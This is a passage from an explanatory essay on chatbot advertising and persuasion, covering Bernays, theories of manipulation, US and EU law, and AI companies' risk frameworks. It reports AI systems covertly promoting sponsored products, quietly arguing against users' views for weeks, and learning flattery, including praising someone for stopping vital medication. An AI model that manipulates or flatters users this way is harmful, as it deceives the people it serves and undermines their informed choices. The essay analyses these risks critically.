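Companies that want to sell something have less need to steer a conversation towards their product, because people already ask chatbots what to buy. *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) describes how advertising had entered chatbots by January 2026. The AI search company Perplexity began experimenting with advertisements in 2024, and Microsoft added them to its Copilot assistant a few months later. Google's AI Mode and Amazon's shopping chatbot Rufus were also showing them. On 16 January, OpenAI announced that it would soon test advertisements in the free version of ChatGPT, although Sam Altman had once called the combination of advertising and AI "unsettling". Meta had started using people's conversations with its AI to choose their advertisements in December 2025.

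Schneier and Sanders expect these companies to follow Google into advertising, which has earned Google more than $1.6 trillion since 2001. They worry most about advertising inside the assistant's answers. A traveller who asks an assistant to plan a holiday can't tell whether the assistant recommends a hotel because it is the best one or because it pays for each mention.

A separate advertisement beside the answer is a much smaller change. In the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, listing sponsored books first with a neutral description made little difference, but instructing the chatbot to promote them raised the share of people choosing a sponsored book by another 34.4 percentage points. Most of the effect therefore came from what the chatbot said about the books, so companies that keep paid placements out of the conversation give up most of it.

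The three factors in the formula are unusually favourable to an advertiser here. The shopper has asked for a recommendation and is paying attention to the answer. The shift is large where the products are similar, and it has to last only until the shopper pays. If one in ten of a bookshop's customers asked such a chatbot for advice, having it promote the sponsored books rather than list them neutrally would move about 3.4 per cent of all purchases to those books (0.1 × 34.4). A political campaign that moved the same share of votes could decide most close elections, but the bookshop would gain only the extra profit on the sponsored books.

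Rival publishers could pay for the same promotion, and much of the advantage would then go to the company that runs the chatbot. That company may hold back for fear of losing customers' trust, particularly if it also sells subscriptions. But trust suffers only if people notice the promotion, and most people who used the promoting chatbot did not.

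## Where persuasion becomes manipulation, and the rules that limit it

A shopper who doesn't notice that a chatbot is promoting certain books may still enjoy the one she buys. People disagree about whether anyone has wronged her, and the law usually intervenes only when the harm is greater. Publicists faced the same question a century ago, and lawmakers have been writing rules for them ever since.

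### Bernays's defence and Dewey's reply

Bernays defended his trade in *Propaganda* by arguing that nobody in a large, complex modern society has time to study every product, candidate and public question, so people let others narrow the choice for them. Committees of wise men could do this, but he thought America had chosen open competition, in which anyone may organise opinion, including rivals with opposing aims. He added that a publicist should turn down dishonest clients and harmful causes.

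Bernays's own methods undermined this defence. Rivals can answer an argument only if they know somebody is making it. Readers who believed that 4,500 doctors had independently recommended a heavy breakfast had no reason to ask what the makers of breakfast cereal would say. Competition also costs money, and the Guatemalan peasants who stood to gain from land reform couldn't afford to take American newspaper editors on a tour of the country.

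The philosopher John Dewey set out the opposing view in *The Public and Its Problems* (1927), although he was mainly answering Lippmann. He agreed that citizens were bewildered but denied that experts could therefore decide for them. He wrote that the person wearing a shoe knows best where it pinches, even if the shoemaker knows best how to mend it. Dewey wanted to improve the conditions for debate and persuasion through free inquiry into social problems, results published in a form ordinary people would read, and discussion in local communities. He warned that people with money at stake would always be tempted to tamper with public opinion.

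Dewey said little about how to build the kind of public he wanted, and he didn't really solve the shortage of time. Bernays also asked people about their problems, but he used the answers to sell them products. A chatbot could help with Dewey's project because it can answer everyone's questions at length, but a paying client could use the same conversations to sell things.

### Four accounts of manipulation

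Philosophers have no agreed definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) reviews several accounts and finds counterexamples to each. Two cases help to compare these accounts: the survey of doctors that Bernays said he used to sell bacon, and a chatbot that makes about 37 claims in favour of a policy in a quarter of an hour, as the AI in the recent experiments did. In the chatbot example, every claim is true, though some were false in the experiments, and the listener knows the chatbot is AI.

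Many philosophers treat manipulation as a kind of trickery that gets someone to adopt a faulty belief, an unsuitable emotion or a bad reason that looks like a good one. The bacon survey fits this description because readers took it for independent medical advice. The chatbot is harder to judge. Giving thirty-seven true facts in favour of a power station and none about its cost can leave a false impression of the evidence as a whole. But people are misled only if they expect the chatbot to give a balanced account, as a reference librarian would, rather than argue one side like a barrister.

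Another view is that manipulation bypasses the listener's reason. Subliminal advertising would be the purest example if it worked as people imagine, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes its power as wildly exaggerated. Taken literally, this view implies that neither Bernays nor the chatbot is manipulative, because Bernays needed his readers to reason that doctors know about health, and the chatbot constantly gives people reasons. A looser version that counts every non-rational influence as manipulation would include a job applicant wearing a good suit.

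Massimo Renzo's version avoids both problems. He holds that manipulators use people's ability to respond to reasons while interfering with it. That describes the bacon survey well, because readers drew a sensible conclusion from evidence that somebody had arranged. Whether it describes the chatbot depends on whether its many claims inform listeners or overwhelm them, and the experiments couldn't separate these effects.

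Joel Rudinow proposed in 1978 that manipulation works by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. Relying on doctors is hardly a weakness, so the bacon survey counts as manipulation only because it deceived people. The chatbot's listeners do have a weakness, since nobody can check 37 claims in fifteen minutes. A developer who chose that number because people couldn't check them all is exploiting this weakness, but one who thought that evidence helps people decide isn't, even if the two chatbots say the same things. Rudinow's account also covers companion apps that make users feel guilty about leaving, even when the apps deceive no one.

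Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. Bernays's survey fits this definition, as does the assistant that quietly argued against its users' economic views for eight weeks. A chatbot that announces it is working for a campaign does not, however many claims it makes. The main objection to the definition is that most people would call nagging and guilt trips manipulative, even though they are obvious to their target.

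Bernays therefore did something questionable on all of these accounts, unless manipulation has to bypass reason literally, but the accounts differ on whether a flood of true claims is manipulative. El-Sayed, Brown and colleagues (2024) distinguish rationally persuasive AI, which relies on relevant facts and sound reasoning, from manipulative AI, which exploits cognitive biases or misrepresents information. Under this distinction, a flood of facts would count as rational persuasion unless the selection of facts misrepresents the evidence.

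Software is also hard to judge because most accounts of manipulation assume that the manipulator intends something. Michael Klenk thinks indifference is enough, so people manipulate others when they choose a method of influence without caring whether it reveals good reasons to the listener. A program that learns from changes in opinion fits this account closely, since its training rewards whatever works. But the account is difficult to use in practice, because the verdict depends on how the chatbot was built, which the listener can't see.

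### Propaganda that creates a public

All these accounts look at what happens in one person's mind. Cory Wimberly argues in *Propaganda: More Than Flawed Messaging* that this misses most of what Bernays was doing. Recent philosophers have mainly treated propaganda as defective messages that damage public debate. Wimberly replies that Bernays had little interest in corrupting the public's reasoning because he thought poorly of it. He thinks Bernays wanted to create a public, a group of people who would do what the client wanted out of custom.

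Wimberly sees the "Torches of Freedom" march as an attempt to make smoking part of being a modern woman, with any false beliefs about cigarettes a by-product. Little about the march was factually false, just as there is nothing false about a music room that makes a family think of buying a piano. He concludes that we should judge propagandists as we judge governments, by how they shape the way people live together.

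Wimberly convincingly explains what Bernays was trying to do, but he deliberately leaves aside whether the methods worked. He calls the march a "mass demonstration" although at most a dozen women took part. If he is right about the aim, checking a chatbot's claims one by one would also miss changes in custom. A company that gets millions of people used to asking its assistant what to buy has changed a custom, even if every answer is accurate.

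### Manipulation for a good cause

Most philosophers don't think manipulation is always wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an interrogator who manipulates a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. A common view is that manipulation always counts against an action, but something more important can outweigh it. Shlomo Cohen goes further and argues that manipulation isn't typically bad, because people use mild forms of it all the time to put one another at ease.

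Bernays, who judged propaganda partly by its cause, would have liked the common view, but it also implies that a persuader should use an honest method if one is available. In the experiments on conspiracy theories, the AI was about as effective at debunking when restricted to accurate arguments, so anyone who wants to talk people out of such theories has little excuse for deceiving them.

### American law on advertisers and foreign agents

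Congress created the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 1914 to protect businesses from unfair competitors. In 1931 the Supreme Court ruled that the commission couldn't act against a misleading advertisement for an obesity cure without showing that it harmed competitors. In 1938 Congress extended the commission's power to practices that deceive consumers. The commission now considers an advertisement deceptive if it is likely to mislead people acting reasonably about something that matters to their choice. Leaving out an important fact can make an advertisement deceptive. Advertisers must also disclose payments and other connections that would affect how much weight people give an endorsement.

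These rules don't cover political persuasion, and they let sellers make vague boasts that no reasonable person would take literally. They are also a poor fit for publicity such as the bacon survey, where the doctors weren't paid and the public read about their answers as news. In *Should There Be Limits on Persuasive Technologies?* (Schneier on Security, 2020), Bruce Schneier and Alicia Wanless point out that persuasion involves more than truth and transparency, and that lawmakers have found its psychology much harder to regulate.

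The Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938 deals with hidden sponsors. In 1934 a House committee investigated Nazi propaganda in the United States and questioned Ivy Lee, who was receiving $25,000 a year from the German chemical company IG Farben. Another American publicity firm, Carl Byoir's, was working for the German tourist office. The committee recommended disclosure instead of a ban. The resulting law, which has several exemptions, requires people who do political or publicity work for a foreign government, party or company to register, reveal their contracts and payments, and label the material they distribute.

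The Foreign Agents Registration Act wouldn't have exposed Bernays's press tours of Guatemala, because United Fruit was an American company. The act also relies on people to register, and prosecutions have been rare. In February 2025 the attorney general, Pam Bondi, told prosecutors to bring criminal charges under it only for conduct resembling traditional espionage. A foreign government that runs a chatbot from its own territory is unlikely to face penalties under the act.

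### What happened when cigarette advertisements left television

Tobacco is the main case in which American law restricted the marketing of a legal product whether or not its advertisements were false. Congress required health warnings on cigarette packets from 1966 and banned cigarette advertisements on radio and television from January 1971.

The ban on broadcast cigarette advertising shows how a restriction can go wrong. Since 1967, regulators had required stations that carried cigarette advertisements to give free airtime to messages against smoking. Consumption fell from about 4,280 cigarettes per adult in 1967 to 3,985 in 1970. The ban ended this obligation, and most of the antismoking messages disappeared. Consumption rose to 4,148 by 1973. Prices and other influences were changing too, so this doesn't prove that the messages had caused the fall. But it suggests that letting someone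 answer an advertisement may reduce consumption more than banning it, at least when companies can move their money to magazines and sponsorship.

In 1998 the largest tobacco manufacturers settled lawsuits with 46 states and accepted further limits on advertising, including a ban on billboards and cartoon characters. They also had to close the Council for Tobacco Research, an industry body that had presented itself as a source of independent science. This was one of the few times American authorities shut down something close to a front group.

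### Professional codes and the seven devices

The code of the Public Relations Society of America directs members to reveal who is behind the causes they promote and lists campaigns for undisclosed interests as an example of misconduct. But nobody has to join the society to practise public relations, so expelled members can keep working. In his later years, Bernays campaigned unsuccessfully for states to license publicists.

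Industry codes have more effect when clients care about them. In September 2017, Britain's public relations trade association expelled the agency Bell Pottinger over a campaign in South Africa that had inflamed racial tension. Clients were already leaving, and the firm collapsed within days. The association acted only after journalists and an opposition party had exposed the campaign.

The Institute for Propaganda Analysis, founded in New York in 1937, tried to prepare the audience instead. It gave schools and discussion groups a list of seven devices:

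- Name-calling gives an opponent or idea a bad label.
- A glittering generality attaches a fine word such as "freedom" to a cause.
- Transfer borrows the prestige of something respected, such as a flag or a church.
- A testimonial uses the support of an admired person.
- "Plain folks" presents the persuader as an ordinary person.
- Card stacking selects only the facts that help.
- The bandwagon tells people that everyone else is already on board.

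Several items on the list describe Bernays's campaigns precisely. But critics noticed at the time that the list helped students recognize the form of a message, not judge whether it was true, so they could learn to dismiss everything equally. The institute closed in 1942, when the United States was at war and needed propaganda of its own.

Later research gives this approach modest support. Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues reported in 2022 that short videos about manipulation techniques, shown as advertisements on YouTube, made viewers about 5 per cent better at recognising the techniques. Viewers who recognise a technique may still be persuaded by it. Such training would also be of limited use against a chatbot that argues mostly with facts. Such a chatbot needs only one of the seven devices, card stacking, and listeners can't spot it unless they know which facts are missing.

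### The European ban on harmful manipulation

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans certain uses of AI, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page lists harmful manipulation first among them. The ban has applied since February 2025. The Commission and national authorities began enforcing the act on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026).

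The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 break the ban into four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. Someone sells, supplies or uses an AI system.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. These have the aim or effect of appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise wouldn't have.
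4. The decision causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

There must also be a plausible causal link between the technique, the decision and the harm. Fines go up to €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Because the penalties are severe, the European Commission wants authorities to interpret the ban narrowly.

The ban can apply even if nobody intended the manipulation. The guidelines mention systems that pick up manipulative techniques from their training data or from the rewards people give them during post-training. A company can defend itself by showing that the behaviour was incidental and that it took suitable precautions. A chatbot that learned to flatter its users and praised someone for stopping vital medication could plausibly fall under the ban.

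Most of the persuasion that researchers have measured would not meet the requirement of significant harm in Article 5 of the EU AI Act. The chatbot that steered people towards sponsored e-books was very effective, but buying an unwanted book isn't significant harm. Changing someone's vote also fits the requirement badly, because the guidelines cover physical, psychological and financial harm, and a voter who changes her mind has usually suffered none of these. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* makes a similar point about political targeting, which can affect citizens significantly without causing the kind of harm that Article 5 requires.

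The guidelines also protect what they call lawful persuasion. A system may appeal to emotions if it does so openly and gives accurate information. Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, quotes the guidelines as calling personalised advertising "not inherently manipulative". A flood of true claims from a chatbot that discloses its purpose would almost certainly be legal. The German regulator's *Prohibited practices* page says that the guidelines aren't binding and that authorities must judge each case separately.

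The ban oddly names subliminal techniques first, although the evidence for them is weak. Schneier and Wanless describe a similar episode in the 1970s, when American regulators declared subliminal advertising illegal even though the stories about hidden images in advertisements were mostly a hoax. Lawmakers seem most willing to ban the techniques that sound most sinister, whereas the best-supported method in the recent experiments is giving people a lot of information.

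### Laws that make software identify itself

Europe's disclosure rules are much broader than its ban. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required companies to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems* say that users of AI must also label deepfakes and AI-generated text on matters of public interest that no person has reviewed. AI output must also carry a mark that software can detect. According to Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, the grace period for older systems ended on 2 December 2026. Companies that leave out the mark risk fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover.

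Article 50 of the EU's AI Act doesn't require a chatbot to disclose who is paying for its arguments or what they are meant to get the user to do. A separate EU law, which has applied since October 2025, requires political advertisements to name their sponsor. Google and Meta stopped selling political advertisements in the EU in response. The law covers paid messages, so it would be difficult to apply to an assistant that gradually favours one party in private conversations.

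The United States has no general federal law requiring bots to disclose that they are artificial. Since July 2019, California has prohibited people from passing a bot off as human to sell something or influence a vote. The law covers bots on public websites and apps, so it may not apply to campaign texts. It doesn't restrict what a bot can argue for if the bot identifies itself. California and New York have more recently required companion chatbots to remind some users that they aren't human.

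More than half of US states had passed laws on AI-made political content by the end of 2025. Most of these laws concern fake images, video or audio of candidates shortly before an election, and would not cover a chatbot arguing in text. The laws also face constitutional objections, because American courts strongly protect political speech, even when it is false. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down two California laws on political deepfakes.

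### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind track

AI companies also have their own rules. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, listed persuasion among four risks the company would track, alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. The highest persuasion rating was for a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. In August 2024 the company rated GPT-4o's persuasion risk as medium, just above the cutoff for low.

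The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) no longer tracks persuasion as a risk. The framework covers only severe harm, which means that thousands of people die or are badly hurt, or that the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. A tracked risk must also be plausible, measurable, impossible with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or irreversible. OpenAI wrote that persuasion didn't meet these criteria and that much of the problem needed society-wide solutions. It said it would instead rely on investigating covert influence operations and on its ban on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying. Fortune (2025) quoted Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, a research institute, who thought the company might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators.

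The history of propaganda doesn't support excluding persuasion from OpenAI's framework on the grounds that its harms aren't severe enough. The study of Rwandan radio attributed the participation of about 51,000 perpetrators in the genocide to a single station. OpenAI's other criteria support the exclusion better, because the station needed nothing more advanced than a transmitter and harm from persuasion usually builds up slowly. But under those criteria, the framework can leave out a risk because it is old and gradual, even if AI makes the harm cheaper to cause. The framework still covers some persuasion in its research category for models that act on their own over long periods, which includes talking people into breaching security.

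Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction in September 2025, when it added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. A model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, leading to severe harm on a large scale. When the company released Gemini 3 Pro two months later, it reported that the model had not reached this threshold.

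One company thus stopped tracking persuasion in response to the same evidence that led another to start. Google DeepMind's threshold is also so high that almost nothing an advertiser or a campaign might do would reach it. Both frameworks are voluntary, and each company decides whether its own model has crossed a threshold.

### Whether labels and warnings work

A label can tell people that they are dealing with AI, that somebody has paid for the message, or that the speaker wants to change their mind. These labels have different effects. Telling people that they are dealing with AI, as Article 50 requires, does little to make an argument less persuasive. In 2025 Isabel Gallegos and colleagues showed about 1,600 Americans policy messages written by AI. They told some participants that AI had written the message, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing about who wrote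 it. The messages were about equally persuasive in all three groups.

The same label can strongly affect whether people listen at all. In 2019, Xueming Luo and colleagues reported on a financial company in China that used software to phone over 6,000 customers and offer them loans. When customers didn't know they were talking to a machine, the software sold about as well as the company's best staff. When it identified itself at the start, sales fell by nearly 80 per cent and customers hung up sooner. People may be more used to talking machines now. But the two results are consistent if an AI label mainly reduces how many people listen. If so, the label should matter most for unwanted calls and texts, and least for an assistant the user has chosen to consult.

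Labels disclosing that content is paid for often fail because few people notice them. Bartosz Wojdynski and Nathaniel Evans found in 2016 that fewer than one in ten readers recognised a sponsored news article as advertising, despite its label. Even people warned about sponsored e-books still mostly took a chatbot's suggestions.

Disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice worse. In an experiment that Daylian Cain and colleagues published in 2005, people guessed the value of a jar of coins with help from an adviser, who in some cases earned more if the guess was too high. Advisers who had to disclose this incentive exaggerated more than those who didn't, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. The guessers made some allowance for the bias, but not enough, and did worse than those whose advisers had disclosed nothing.

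The British experiment on transparency found that telling people a chatbot is meant to persuade them works better. But voters in the American, Canadian and Polish experiments knew the chatbot's purpose, and their views still shifted. A warning gives people a reason to be suspicious, but it doesn't identify which of 37 claims is wrong or what the chatbot has left out.

### Old rules in a private conversation

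The duty not to deceive customers carries over to AI fairly easily. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about refunds for bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The FTC's 2024 rule against fake reviews covers reviews attributed to people who don't exist, so a business can't avoid it by using AI to invent reviewers.

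Enforcement is harder with chatbots because regulators can read a newspaper advertisement but not a million private chats. Chatbots are still easier to police in one respect than door-to-door salesmen, whose conversations left no trace. A chatbot's operator can keep a complete record, and the instructions to favour a product exist in writing. Regulators could demand those instructions, much as the foreign agents law requires disclosure of contracts, or they could have testers pose as customers. Neither requires reading private conversations. But the instructions won't reveal everything, since a model can also learn to favour something during training.

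Persuasion by chatbot weakens the right of reply more than any other protection, because rivals can't answer arguments they never see. Bernays's defence depended on rivals competing for the same public, and broadcasters in the late 1960s had to let opponents of smoking answer the tobacco companies. A chatbot could present the other side, but the company paying for the conversation has no reason to want that, and no current rule in Europe or the United States generally requires it.

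Contract law may have the most relevant old rule for an assistant that someone has trusted for months. Courts can cancel an agreement if one party obtained it through undue influence, for example when a carer persuades a dependent patient to sign over a house. The patient has to show that the carer abused a position of trust, but not that the carer lied. No court has yet settled whether a company can hold such a position through its chatbot. The rule would also help only people who realise what has happened and can afford to sue, and it would not help someone who was persuaded only to change their vote.
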